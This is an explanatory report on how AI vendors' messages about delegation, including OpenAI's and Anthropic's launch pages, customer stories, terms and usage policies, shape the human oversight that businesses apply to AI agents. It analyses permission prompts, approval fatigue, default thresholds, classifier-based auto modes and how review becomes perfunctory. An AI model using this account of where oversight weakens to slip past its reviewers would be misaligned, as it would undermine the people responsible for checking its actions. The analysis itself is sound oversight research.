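# How AI developers' messages about delegation affect the way businesses oversee AI agents

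## What is an oversight norm, and how could a vendor's message change one?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Where a chatbot can draft an email to a supplier, an agent can also send it and then pay the supplier. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. Delegation means giving an agent a goal and letting it choose and carry out the steps. A deployer is a business that uses an agent in its own operations.

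The model inside an agent often comes from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer may sell the agent, or another software company may build one on the developer's model and sell it. "Vendor" here means either company. Vendors address deployers through promotion (keynotes, advertisements, customer stories), through deployment guidance, and through the contracts, usage policies, manuals and safety reports that accompany the product. Deployment guidance is what a developer tells customers about where, how and under what supervision to use its product.

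Businesses that deploy AI agents have to decide how much a person should check the agents' work. An oversight norm is the amount and kind of human checking a business treats as normal, whether written down or only practised. The question is whether vendors' messages change that norm, and how anyone could tell.

A looser norm can be justified. If an agent makes almost no mistakes, a firm that stops reading its work loses little and saves a reviewer's salary. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output or action when checking it would have shown it to be wrong. A vendor's message does damage when it leads firms to check less than the agent's actual performance justifies or, in principle, when it frightens them into checking far too much.

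### Four ways to oversee an agent

A business that deploys an agent to pay invoices could oversee it in several ways. It could have a person approve each action, in which case the agent stops before every payment and shows a permission prompt, a request to approve that one action. A manager could instead approve a plan, such as a list of the forty payments due this week, and let the agent carry it out. Someone could review the finished work by reading the ledger afterwards, in full or by sample. Or a person could monitor the payments as they go out, with the power to interrupt.

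People in the industry use "human in the loop" loosely for all of these. Strictly, the term means that a person must approve or review an agent's work before it takes effect. That includes approving actions and approving plans, but not reading the ledger after a payment has been made.

Approving every action is the hardest form of oversight to keep up, though it looks the safest. Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each item, she is back to making decisions one at a time and loses the time she meant to save. Approving many requests in a row also leads to approval fatigue, a loss of attention. If she looks only at periodic summaries, she may recognise a harmful pattern after the harm has happened. Baum and colleagues conclude that the person has to do part of the oversight before the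 agent starts, by setting limits, values and conditions for escalation, and then inspect the results and revise the limits. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure how well such limits work.

In an ordinary finance department, the limits would be something like a spending threshold or a list of approved suppliers. They matter because a threshold determines which actions a person sees, and someone can change it in a minute.

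### The rule on paper and the habit in the office

An organisation's actual practice can differ from its written rules. In *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) examined the AI guidelines of 52 news organisations in twelve countries. Forty-four required human supervision in some form, but only four mentioned any way of enforcing the guidelines. These documents concern AI-made text and images and predate current agents, but they show how easily an organisation can promise supervision without deciding who will make sure it happens.

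*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers one explanation for such promises. It argues that many formal structures reflect the rules that the surrounding society regards as rational. An organisation adopts them partly to keep the support of the people it depends on, and its work may change little. A firm might write "human in the loop" into its policy because auditors and customers expect the phrase.

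The phrase is also vaguer than it seems. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) analysed 698 discussion threads from the first week of two Reddit forums about agents. On the forum for people who run their own agents, "control" meant permissions, limits on execution and ways to undo mistakes, while on the forum about a social network for agents, it was more about legitimacy and who answers for what an agent posts. A forum's first week of posts by hobbyists is weak evidence about companies, and a single analyst assigned the topics to themes. Still, two firms with identically worded policies could easily mean different things by them.

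Anyone studying oversight norms needs to measure behaviour: what share of an agent's actions a person looks at, how long the person spends on each, and what share of wrong actions the person stops.

### Why an outside message might matter at all

Organisational research gives several reasons to doubt that each firm sets its level of checking by assessing its own risks.

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, describe three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law, public expectation and organisations on which a firm depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads firms to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share training and carry their habits from job to job. DiMaggio and Powell expected copying particularly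 where "technologies are poorly understood" or goals are ambiguous, and both conditions apply to AI agents in a finance department.

The newsroom guidelines offer a partial test. Of the 33 whose publication date Becker and colleagues could establish, 29 appeared in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The guidelines converged on transparency and human supervision. Early ones from the BBC and the Bavarian broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk sat at the centre of the main cluster, and The Journalist's Resource quotes the researchers' description of them as "influential benchmarks for others". But the convergence had limits. Becker and colleagues broke each document into five-word sequences and scored every pair from 0 (the same sequences) to 1 (none shared). The most common score was above 0.6 for the AI guidelines and between 0.4 and 0.6 for ten general editorial guidelines, so the AI guidelines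 were less alike, though translation and shared language make the comparison less reliable. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) also reports that AI guidelines vary significantly even within one sector.

So organisations do copy one another, though incompletely. In this case, a requirement to supervise spread from the leaders. Copying could also spread looser oversight, depending on who goes first and what they do.

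*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief that some technique is at the forefront of rational management. "Fashion setters", who supply ideas for others to copy, spread this belief. The standard example is the quality circle, a regular meeting at which workers discuss how to improve the product. By one estimate, 90% of Fortune 500 companies had adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey suggested that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987. The paper's fashion setters are consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools. The list doesn't include technology vendors, so applying the theory to AI developers stretches it, although a developer that publishes advice on how to reorganise a company does much the same job.

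Abrahamson argued that managers also adopt fashionable techniques to solve real technical and economic problems, and that fashion setters succeed only by sensing what managers already want. In a reply published the same year, *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, Abrahamson (1996) complained that both critics and admirers had missed this point.

The closest theory to this question comes from information systems research. In *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation*, Swanson and Ramiller (1997) proposed that a new technology spreads with the help of an "organizing vision", an idea of what the technology is for that many organisations develop together. The vision helps people interpret the technology, makes adopting it legitimate, and mobilises the economic roles around it. Most of the vision forms early, and the hesitant majority then relies on it to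 understand the technology. "Hand whole tasks to agents and let people handle the exceptions" could be such a vision. If so, it contains an oversight norm from the start, and late adopters would receive the norm along with the technology.

Researchers in the same tradition distinguish mindful adoption, in which a firm reasons about an innovation from its own circumstances, from mindless adoption, in which it adopts one because others have. A vendor's message should have less effect on a mindful firm, or at least a different effect, because the firm would treat the message as a claim to test.

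The evidence supports all this only moderately well. Kim and Miranda (2018), in *20 Years Old but Still a Teenager?*, reviewed two decades of work on organizing visions and judged the theory to be at an intermediate stage of development "at best". They classed no article as a "tester", meaning one that checks existing claims against firmly grounded hypotheses. Swanson, Ramiller and Wang (2025), in *Organizing vision revisited and reimagined for a changing world*, have since reviewed more than 150 publications on some 46 technologies, sorting them by whether they concern the promotion of a vision, its reception or its enactment. That division is useful for agents because evidence about one stage doesn't establish what happens at another. A keynote is promotion, a finance director's reading of it is reception, and what the clerk does in daily work is enactment, which studies of keynotes don't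 measure.

### From the sales presentation to the approval rule

A hypothetical kitchen-fittings manufacturer has 250 employees and receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. A clerk matches each invoice to an order and a delivery note, and the finance manager approves each payment. Each approval takes her a minute, which adds up to about 33 hours a month. A vendor visits the firm to present an AI agent that pays invoices.

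A vendor's message can change an oversight norm by changing what a business believes about the agent's reliability. When one slide gives the agent's accuracy as 98%, the finance manager takes this to mean "almost always right" and expects to do less checking. But at 2,000 invoices a month, 98% accuracy leaves 40 wrong, and the figure may come from customers with tidier paperwork. How much checking is justified depends on whether those 40 errors are misfiled receipts or duplicate payments of $30,000.

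The slides call the product an "AI accounts-payable specialist". This job-like label could also change how the manager oversees the product, even if nobody's estimate of its error rate changed. She knows to watch a new specialist closely for a month and then step back, and she may do the same with software whose errors do not follow the pattern of a new employee's. Experiments can test whether the label alone has this effect, and researchers have run one on AI "employees".

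The finance director next sees a video in which a distributor of about the same size explains that its staff now look only at exceptions. This customer story works through mimetic pressure. The director was unsure what a sensible firm does with such an agent and now has an answer from a peer. The distributor has its own reasons to tell the story. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, companies that the press associated more often with a fashionable technology had better reputations the following year, even when they had not invested in it. A firm can thus gain from appearing to delegate boldly while its clerks still check everything, and its imitators would copy the delegation they see.

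The firm buys the agent and switches it on. A default setting is the configuration a customer gets without choosing one, and this product's default lets payments under $5,000 to known suppliers go through without a permission prompt. Of the 2,000 monthly invoices, 1,700 qualify, so the manager now sees 300. Nobody at the firm chose the $5,000 limit. The default changes what the manager reviews without persuading anyone, so it would have the same effect if the manager had missed the vendor's presentation.

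The last route by which a vendor's message can change a norm is through people who help write the rules. In the third month, the kitchen-fittings firm's auditors ask for a written policy. A consultant adapts a template from the vendor's onboarding specialist, and the resulting policy requires a person to review all payments above $5,000. That threshold began as a default setting and is now signed company policy. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, notes that DiMaggio and Powell singled out consulting firms as a source of pressure towards sameness. Arthur, writing about higher education, argues that organisations imitate one another in hiring consultants, who then spread particular practices among their clients.

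By then the practice has changed again. The policy still requires a person to review every large payment, but the manager clears her 70 or so weekly requests in ten minutes on Friday, spending under nine seconds on each.

All five routes could have tightened the norm instead. The vendor could have shown the 40 errors, shipped the agent with a $500 threshold, or filmed a customer who caught a fraud by checking the small payments. A mindful firm could have ignored most of the presentation, run the agent alongside the clerk for a month, counted the agent's mistakes on the firm's own invoices, and based the threshold on what those mistakes would have cost.

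### The same story without the vendor's message

Everything in that story could have happened for other reasons. Abrahamson's definition of fashion allows for this by excluding surges that occur because a regulator mandates a technique or because the technique closes a real gap in performance.

The most obvious rival explanation for a relaxed oversight norm is that the models have improved. If the clerk's own records showed the agent's mistakes falling from 40 a month to four, the firm would sensibly check less, regardless of the slides. Kim and Miranda describe a "rational-economic" school, which holds that effective and efficient technologies spread and poor ones do not, and a relaxed oversight norm could be a simple example of this.

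Cost pressure would have the same effect even if the agent did not improve. If the clerk leaves and the firm does not replace him, no one has the 33 hours a month that approvals take. Competition creates a related pressure, because a firm that deliberates for ten days loses money if its rivals pay suppliers in two and win early-payment discounts.

Incidents, insurers and regulators would mostly push towards more checking. One duplicated payment of $40,000 may change an approval rule more than many vendor presentations would. An insurer could make a second signature a condition of covering payment fraud. The European Union's AI Act, as Baum and colleagues note, makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. Interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) suggest that regulation strongly affects where norms come from. A bank in the study required a human in the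 loop for every AI system, and a firm in enterprise services described the situation as "Wild West externally, internal policies emerging". Firms with no external regulator must write for themselves the rules that regulated industries get from outside. If vendors' messages have an effect anywhere, the first place to look is among firms that are still writing those rules.

### Why a correlation would not settle it

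If customers of a vendor that recommends hands-off delegation check their agents much less than customers of a cautious vendor, the vendors' messages may not be the cause, because firms choose their vendors. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms had already decided to check only exceptions and the other 50 to check everything, and that neither vendor's message changes how any firm checks its agents. If 40 of the firms that check only exceptions and 10 of those that check everything buy from the hands-off vendor, and the rest buy from the cautious one, then 80% of the hands-off vendor's customers will check only exceptions, compared with 20% of the cautious vendor's.

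A company that calls its agent a "digital colleague" may check it less because of the phrase, or may have started using the phrase because it already trusted the agent. Customers can also influence vendors, since a vendor that listens to its market will say what the market is ready to hear. Researchers on management fashion also have difficulty separating the two directions of influence. Abrahamson and Michigan, in *The interrelation between supply and demand in the market for management fashions*, call the idea that promoters and adopters shape each other "largely untested", because most studies have looked at only one side. A vendor may also release a better model, a bolder slogan and looser default settings at the same time, and any of them could have caused a later drop in checking.

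Researchers can avoid the problem of choice by randomly assigning people to see different descriptions of the same agent output, with the same planted errors, and counting how many errors each group catches. If the groups differ, the description caused the difference. But people who spend an hour checking a stranger's invoices may behave differently from people who have worked in a finance department for a year, and no firm's policy is at stake. A vendor could run a more realistic test by randomly varying its onboarding text or default setting among real customers and comparing their approval logs. Few outsiders could run that study, since the vendor holds both the product and the logs.

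Without randomisation, the best evidence would come from a vendor changing its guidance or a threshold while keeping the model the same, and giving some customers the change months before others. Researchers could then compare the two groups' behaviour. A sudden shift in only the early group would be hard to attribute to cost pressure or better models, which should affect both groups.

Documents can help researchers study the rule-writing route in particular. The five-word comparison that Becker and colleagues used on newsrooms would also show whether deployers' policies share wording with vendors' templates. *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026) compares numerical representations of whole sentences in university and business-school policies, so its method can also detect paraphrase. Researchers would need dates to tell who borrowed from whom, and drafts or interviews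 to rule out a common source such as an auditor's checklist. Even a perfect match would prove only that the wording had spread. At the kitchen-fittings firm, it would show where the $5,000 came from but would not reveal the nine seconds.

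## What do frontier developers tell businesses about delegation?

The vendor's slides for the kitchen-fittings manufacturer were hypothetical, but frontier developers publish plenty of similar sales material. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI alone launched five products for handing work to agents. OpenAI's launch pages and Anthropic's customer stories are good evidence of what the companies told customers, but not of what customers did, because each company picked its own examples and had something to sell.

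Most of the claims are about what agents can do, but the developers also describe agents as colleagues, warn that time is short, point to other firms that already delegate to agents, and assure customers that they will stay in control. A firm can test a claim about capability, for example by trying an agent on its own invoices, but it can't test the description of agents as colleagues or the warning about falling behind in the same way.

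### How much work a customer can hand over

OpenAI's description of what a customer can delegate grew broader over the year. On 5 February, OpenAI (2026) announced Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents that could take on "many of the tasks people already do on a computer". In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) described agents that a whole team can share and that run in the cloud "so they can keep working even when you're not". By 9 July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) had announced ChatGPT Work, an agent that could take on "entire workflows with a single request".

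On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". On 2 December OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that "take on ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before anyone asks. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says readers will feel a dot's real value when it delivers finished work before they have thought to request it.

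An agent with an ongoing responsibility is harder to oversee than one with a specific task. A manager who asks for this week's supplier payments knows that work is under way and roughly what it should look like. If the agent decides for itself that something needs doing, she may not hear about it until it is done, unless she has set limits in advance or the agent stops to ask. In OpenAI's own example, the dot does stop to ask. It notices that a television has become cheaper and starts a refund request "once you approve".

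Few of these claims come with numbers that would help a customer decide how much to check. The launch of Presence, a product for customer-service and internal agents, is a partial exception. OpenAI (2026) reported on 22 July that Presence runs its English-language phone support line and resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance. OpenAI writes that the agent met or exceeded OpenAI's benchmarks for human support staff, but it gives no error rate, so a buyer can't tell how many of those calls the agent resolved wrongly. OpenAI also counts it as progress that handoffs to people fell by 15 percentage points in ten days, but the drop is an improvement only if the callers did not need a person.

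One customer story in Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* is more useful. The security company eSentire compared the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude with those of its most senior analysts on 1,000 real investigations. Anthropic reports 95% agreement, which would leave about 50 disagreements for eSentire to examine before deciding how much of the agent's work to read.

### Agents as staff

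OpenAI calls the agents on its Frontier platform "AI coworkers" and invites teams to "hire" them. It says it started from how companies already manage people, with onboarding, feedback, access to the right systems, and boundaries. The comparison to employees suggests close supervision at first and less later. OpenAI writes that the coworkers build memories, learn "what good looks like" and become "dependable teammates".

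OpenAI chose a different image for dots, "an extension of you". People check a coworker's work because someone else did it, but the newer phrase doesn't imply that anyone else is involved.

In its 2025 Work Trend Index, an annual report on office work, Microsoft predicted the rise of the "agent boss", a worker who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them. In the last of the report's three stages of adoption, people set the direction, agents run entire business processes, and people check in as needed. This comes closer than most promotional statements to proposing an oversight norm, but Microsoft leaves firms to decide what "as needed" means. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents, and OpenAI's launch page for dots has a section on bringing specialist dots to Agent 365.

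### The firms that are ahead

In its Frontier announcement, OpenAI wrote that "the pressure to catch up is increasing" and that the gap between early leaders and everyone else "is growing fast". Just before this warning, it described three unnamed companies. A manufacturer had cut production optimisation work from six weeks to one day, an investment company had used agents across its whole sales process, and an energy producer had raised output by up to 5%. OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber as early adopters, but the only executive it quoted, from State Farm, talked about giving employees better tools and did not mention any work that runs without employees.

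Such examples exert the mimetic pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, and here they also come with a deadline. The Presence announcement relies on peer examples backed by little evidence. Under the heading "Proven in leading enterprises", OpenAI lists the bank BBVA as "exploring" voice support, SoftBank as "testing" customer conversations in Japanese, and IAG as "exploring" support during severe weather. The only deployment there with reported results is OpenAI's own phone line.

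Surveys can serve as peer examples on a larger scale. Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025. They found that 57% of the leaders' organisations used agents for work with several stages and that 80% reported measurable financial returns. Anthropic also reports that 42% trusted coding agents to lead development work "with human oversight". It does not define the oversight, so the 42% could include a firm that reads every line of code and another that skims a summary. The publication ends with an invitation to contact Anthropic's sales team. *The ROI of AI*, Google's 2025 survey of about 3,500 senior leaders, similarly reported that a little over half used agents.

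Under the heading "Enterprises are delegating, not collaborating", Anthropic reports that 77% of business use through its API, the interface that companies use to build Claude into their own software, showed patterns of automation, meaning that firms handed over complete tasks. The figure for consumers was around 50%. The 77% does not measure checking, because a firm can hand over a complete task and still read the result. Anthropic also found that conversations in which users delegated a whole task rose from 27% to 39% of the total in eight months. It concluded that enterprises "are moving toward full task handoff", but did not show that those conversations came from enterprises. It left open whether better models or growing trust caused the rise.

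The boldest advice in Anthropic's publication comes from Alex Holt, a consultant at Accenture, who writes that the limit on returns is a company's willingness to "redistribute authority, redesign workflows, and trust intelligent systems with consequential decisions", not the technology. Holt does not discuss how a company should check whether the systems deserve that trust. Consulting firms are among the fashion setters in Abrahamson's theory, and Anthropic has printed this one's advice in its own sales literature.

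### "You stay in control"

The quotations above are misleading on their own, because all five OpenAI launches pair the promise of independent work with assurances about control, often within a few paragraphs. The assurances about dots appear on the launch page, under the heading "You're always in control", and in a companion piece, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

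| Product | What the agent can do alone | What OpenAI tells customers about control |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier (February) | Investigate a failed hardware test from start to finish | Each agent has its own identity, explicit permissions and guardrails |
| Workspace agents (April) | Run on a schedule while the user is away | The customer can require approval for steps such as sending an email |
| ChatGPT Work (July) | Carry a workflow through from one request | The user decides when the agent checks in and when it needs approval |
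| Presence (July) | Handle a billing call and take actions the company has approved in advance | The company decides when a person takes over |
| Dots (September) | Work continuously towards a goal | The user can write custom rules, and a separate check precedes actions |

Among these controls, permissions limit what an agent can reach, so an agent without access to the payroll cannot damage it. But permissions do not make anyone check the work the agent is allowed to do. The invoice agent at the kitchen-fittings firm needs permission to pay invoices, and that permission would cover all 40 of the wrong ones each month.

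OpenAI mostly presents human approval as an option. "You can require the agent to ask for permission," it writes of workspace agents. The customer has to decide which steps are sensitive, and the pages offer only brief examples. A finance manager would learn that she can set a threshold, but not how to choose one. The pages also don't suggest what share of finished work someone should read, or how a firm might tell that it is reading too little.

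Some of the checking is automatic. OpenAI's Auto-review feature uses its most advanced models to examine important actions in ChatGPT Work before they happen. This could well catch mistakes that a tired manager would miss, but a customer who reads about "another layer of protection" might wrongly count this automatic check as human supervision. OpenAI's accounts of its own finance work also shift toward automatic checking. In April it described an agent that prepares parts of the month-end close, along with the inputs and control totals that a reviewer needs. In July it listed verifying the results among the jobs that ChatGPT Work helps with.

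Large customers also get dots without deciding to adopt them. OpenAI stated on 2 December that dots "are enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise", its plan for large organisations, but Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that the default would start on 13 January, after a free trial. In both accounts, employees get the agent unless an administrator turns it off. The default makes dots available but doesn't determine which actions need approval. Ortiz also reported a new view in which users can watch, stop or redirect a dot's background work.

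### Customers who leave the agent running

Anthropic's customer stories describe unattended work more concretely, and its limits more frankly, than OpenAI's do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 7 August 2026) reports interviews with staff at three companies that use auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto mode, by then the default, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether an action looks harmful. Vorwerck presents human approval as a source of delay: once sessions run for hours or multiply, "that oversight becomes the bottleneck".

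Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all of his coding and often has three or four sessions open at once. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone can still inspect before they take effect. He makes an exception for work that touches other teams. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back to interactive mode and reads each review before it goes out.

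At Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, Martin Emde has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December and lets some jobs, such as compiling daily notes, run on their own. Emde's colleague Chad Kunsman, who told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," switches out of auto mode and checks each step by hand when a session can change production infrastructure.

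Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. Evan Magnussen, its manager of platform engineering, said that staff "don't have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore". But he set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. He also said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build workflows without telemetry, the automatic logging of what agents do.

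Each of the three customers Anthropic featured has someone who relies heavily on the agent but holds back the actions that are hardest to undo or that reach another person. They also have engineers who maintain blocked-command lists, a filtered connection to outside tools, or logs. A kitchen-fittings firm has none of these. If its finance director copied the overnight run but missed the exceptions, the firm would oversee its agent less strictly than the customers it copied. Because Anthropic chose which customers to feature, these three cases can't show how common such exceptions are. The accounts are also what the customers told the vendor, and there are no approval logs to check them against.

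### What executives have said

OpenAI's executives have mostly avoided talking about unsupervised work. When Frontier launched, Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the future was "about humans and AI collaborating on one platform" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*). Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product, said in an interview with the Financial Times that he wants to build a personal agent that can help "across everything in your life" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, introduced dots as "the real deal version of AI we've always imagined" (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*).

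Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, came closest to describing a division of labour. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, published in September, Friar (2026) wrote that the company's researchers were "delegating increasingly complex tasks to agents" and that the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Friar added that people "still set research priorities and judge results". Judging all the results closely would take a lot of work at that ratio, and Friar does not explain how the researchers manage it.

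In the same months, the heads of these companies called for frontier development to slow down. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) recalls that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the call in September and that Altman was among those who backed it. On 30 November, The Next Web reported, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Two days later, OpenAI opened dots to many more people. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes in its headline that the September launch of dots came less than a day after OpenAI had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

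The two messages are compatible. The calls for a slowdown concern models much stronger than today's, while dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Someone can reasonably want governments to slow the development of stronger models and still want customers to make full use of current ones. But a business that hears both messages could wrongly assume that only AI labs and legislators need to be cautious, and that it doesn't need to be careful with the agent in its own accounts department.

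### Words the press added

Many managers will have first met these products in the news, and some of the strongest language about the lack of supervision comes from journalists. Goldman wrote in Fortune that OpenAI's new agents would manage tasks "without much human hand-holding", in the same article that quoted Simo on collaboration. OpenAI titled its April announcement "Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT", and the technology site Neowin added the word "autonomous" in its headline, *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*. In November, the summary line of Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) described dots as agents that work "without any supervision or assistance". OpenAI's nearest wording is the heading "Dots can work on their own", which is on the same page as its section on approvals.

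Other reports kept the qualification. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* has an equally bold headline, but the article includes OpenAI's point that the user decides what the agent can access and when it needs approval. A study of how vendors' messages affect oversight would therefore need to record which version people read. If Engadget's readers then checked their agents less than readers of OpenAI's launch page did, OpenAI's wording would be at most part of the cause.

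Some buyers seem to have expected agents that need no supervision. In March, the research firm Gartner warned technology companies that had promised fully autonomous agents that they could lose customers. Buyers were comparing the human oversight the agents required with the job cuts they had expected, according to Gartner's *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026). The public summary includes no vendor names or figures, and Gartner sells advice to the companies it was warning. If the warning is right, though, those customers believed the promise when they bought the agents and found out afterwards how much checking the work still needed.

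## What do the contracts, manuals and safety reports say?

Buyers can't learn from a launch page how much checking an agent needs. In their contracts, usage policies, manuals and safety reports, developers are much clearer about who has to supervise the agent, and it is nearly always the customer. They give less guidance on how much supervision is enough.

### Who has to check the work

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have the most direct clause on agents, in a section on dots and other agentic features. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and is responsible for what the agent does. The customer must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting clear instructions and limits and "reviewing actions and communications". Anyone who lets an agent spend money must give it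 purchase guidance, monitor the accounts, and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. These terms prevail over the customer's main contract if the two conflict.

Suppose the kitchen-fittings firm ran its invoice agent under this clause. Each month 1,700 payments go through without a permission prompt. OpenAI does not require a person to approve each one, and the $5,000 threshold might well count as an appropriate limit. But the duty to review actions has no exception for small ones, so if nobody ever reads the ledger, the firm has probably not met it. It is unclear whether reading one payment in twenty would be enough, because OpenAI gives no figure and no method for choosing one.

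Older contract language fits agents less well. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its main contract for business customers, made the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for judging their accuracy. The US federal agency version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes it the customer's job to decide whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate, before using or sharing Outputs". Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for schools, contain the same sentence. The 17 June 2025 version of Anthropic's standard commercial terms was still current on 21 October 2026, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.

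The phrase "before using or sharing" makes sense only when there is a pause between the model producing something and the customer acting on it, as with a drafted email. When an agent makes a payment, the money has gone before the customer has anything to evaluate. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 do treat "Actions" separately from outputs, and make the user responsible for all of them. The federal terms don't mention agents, but have much the same effect because they make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account".

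OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) required customers to evaluate outputs "including by utilizing human review". The 2025 agreement kept the duty to evaluate but dropped those words. By November 2026, OpenAI had reintroduced review, this time for agents and in more detail.

OpenAI used to do some of the checking itself. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) records that until October 2022 developers had to wait for the company to approve the applications they submitted. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Probably no company could approve every deployment today, but the change means that customers no longer get an outside review of their plans.

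### Where a person must review

Both companies require human review for some uses. OpenAI's current usage policy, in force since 20 November 2026, forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It lists twelve areas, including employment, housing, insurance, medicine and credit. The rule covered high-stakes "decisions" in a copy of the *Usage policies* printed in November 2025. The new text also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. This change matters for agents because one could do serious harm by filing someone's benefits form with the wrong date, which most people wouldn't call a decision.

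Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more precise. The current text took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. In eleven high-risk areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the result. The person affected must be told that AI was involved. xAI, the maker of Grok, also prohibits high-stakes automated decisions in its consumer terms, according to Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* (2026), which compares four developers' consumer terms as of April 2026.

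These rules would not require the kitchen-fittings firm to check its invoices if it used Claude. Anthropic excludes business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual, as well as carrying out a decision that a person has already made. OpenAI's rule is harder to apply. Its list includes "financial activities", which could cover paying a supplier, but an ordinary payment to a company would rarely affect a person's rights. If the firm also used the agent to set warehouse shifts, a qualified person would have to review every rota, because Anthropic lists "setting or changing shifts, hours, or pay" among its high-risk uses.

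Anthropic's mandatory human reviews exist to protect people outside the business that deploys Claude, so decisions in those people's favor are exempt. Where the law allows, an insurer may let Claude pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review any refusal or reduced payment, because a wrong refusal hurts the claimant. A wrong payment hurts only the insurer, and a deployer that wants to prevent such losses has to write its own rules.

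Anthropic's policy is strictest about machinery. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone and no person approves its commands, a qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Something independent of the model must also enforce limits on speed, force or dose. This is close to the advance limits that Baum and colleagues recommend. For agents that act only through software, the policy's specific guideline just makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents, and the agents' actions, comply with the policy. Anthropic does not ask for a comparable limit on payments, such as one enforced by the bank's own system.

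It is also unclear how either company would know whether the review took place, because the approval happens on the customer's side. Anthropic monitors use and can warn, throttle or suspend a customer, and the federal terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about compliance. But a manager who approves each request in nine seconds without reading it leaves the same record as one who reads it, unless somebody checks the timings. The word "meaningfully" ought to rule out such approvals, but Anthropic does not define it.

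### What a mistake would cost the developer

The developers also limit what they would owe if an agent did damage. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide their business services "as is", with narrow exceptions, and neither guarantees accurate output. Both also exclude lost profits and cap their total liability.

| Terms | Most the developer would normally owe |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement (2025 version) | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
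| Anthropic, US federal agencies | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, schools | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, beta services | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
| Google, consumer terms (May 2024) | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| xAI, consumer terms (April 2026) | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater |

If the kitchen-fittings firm paid OpenAI $1,500 a month, the cap would be $18,000. One duplicate payment of $30,000 would exceed that, and the firm would still have to show that OpenAI was liable. The caps have exceptions, such as gross negligence in OpenAI's case, and the business caps generally limit what the customer owes too. How far a court would enforce the caps depends on liability law.

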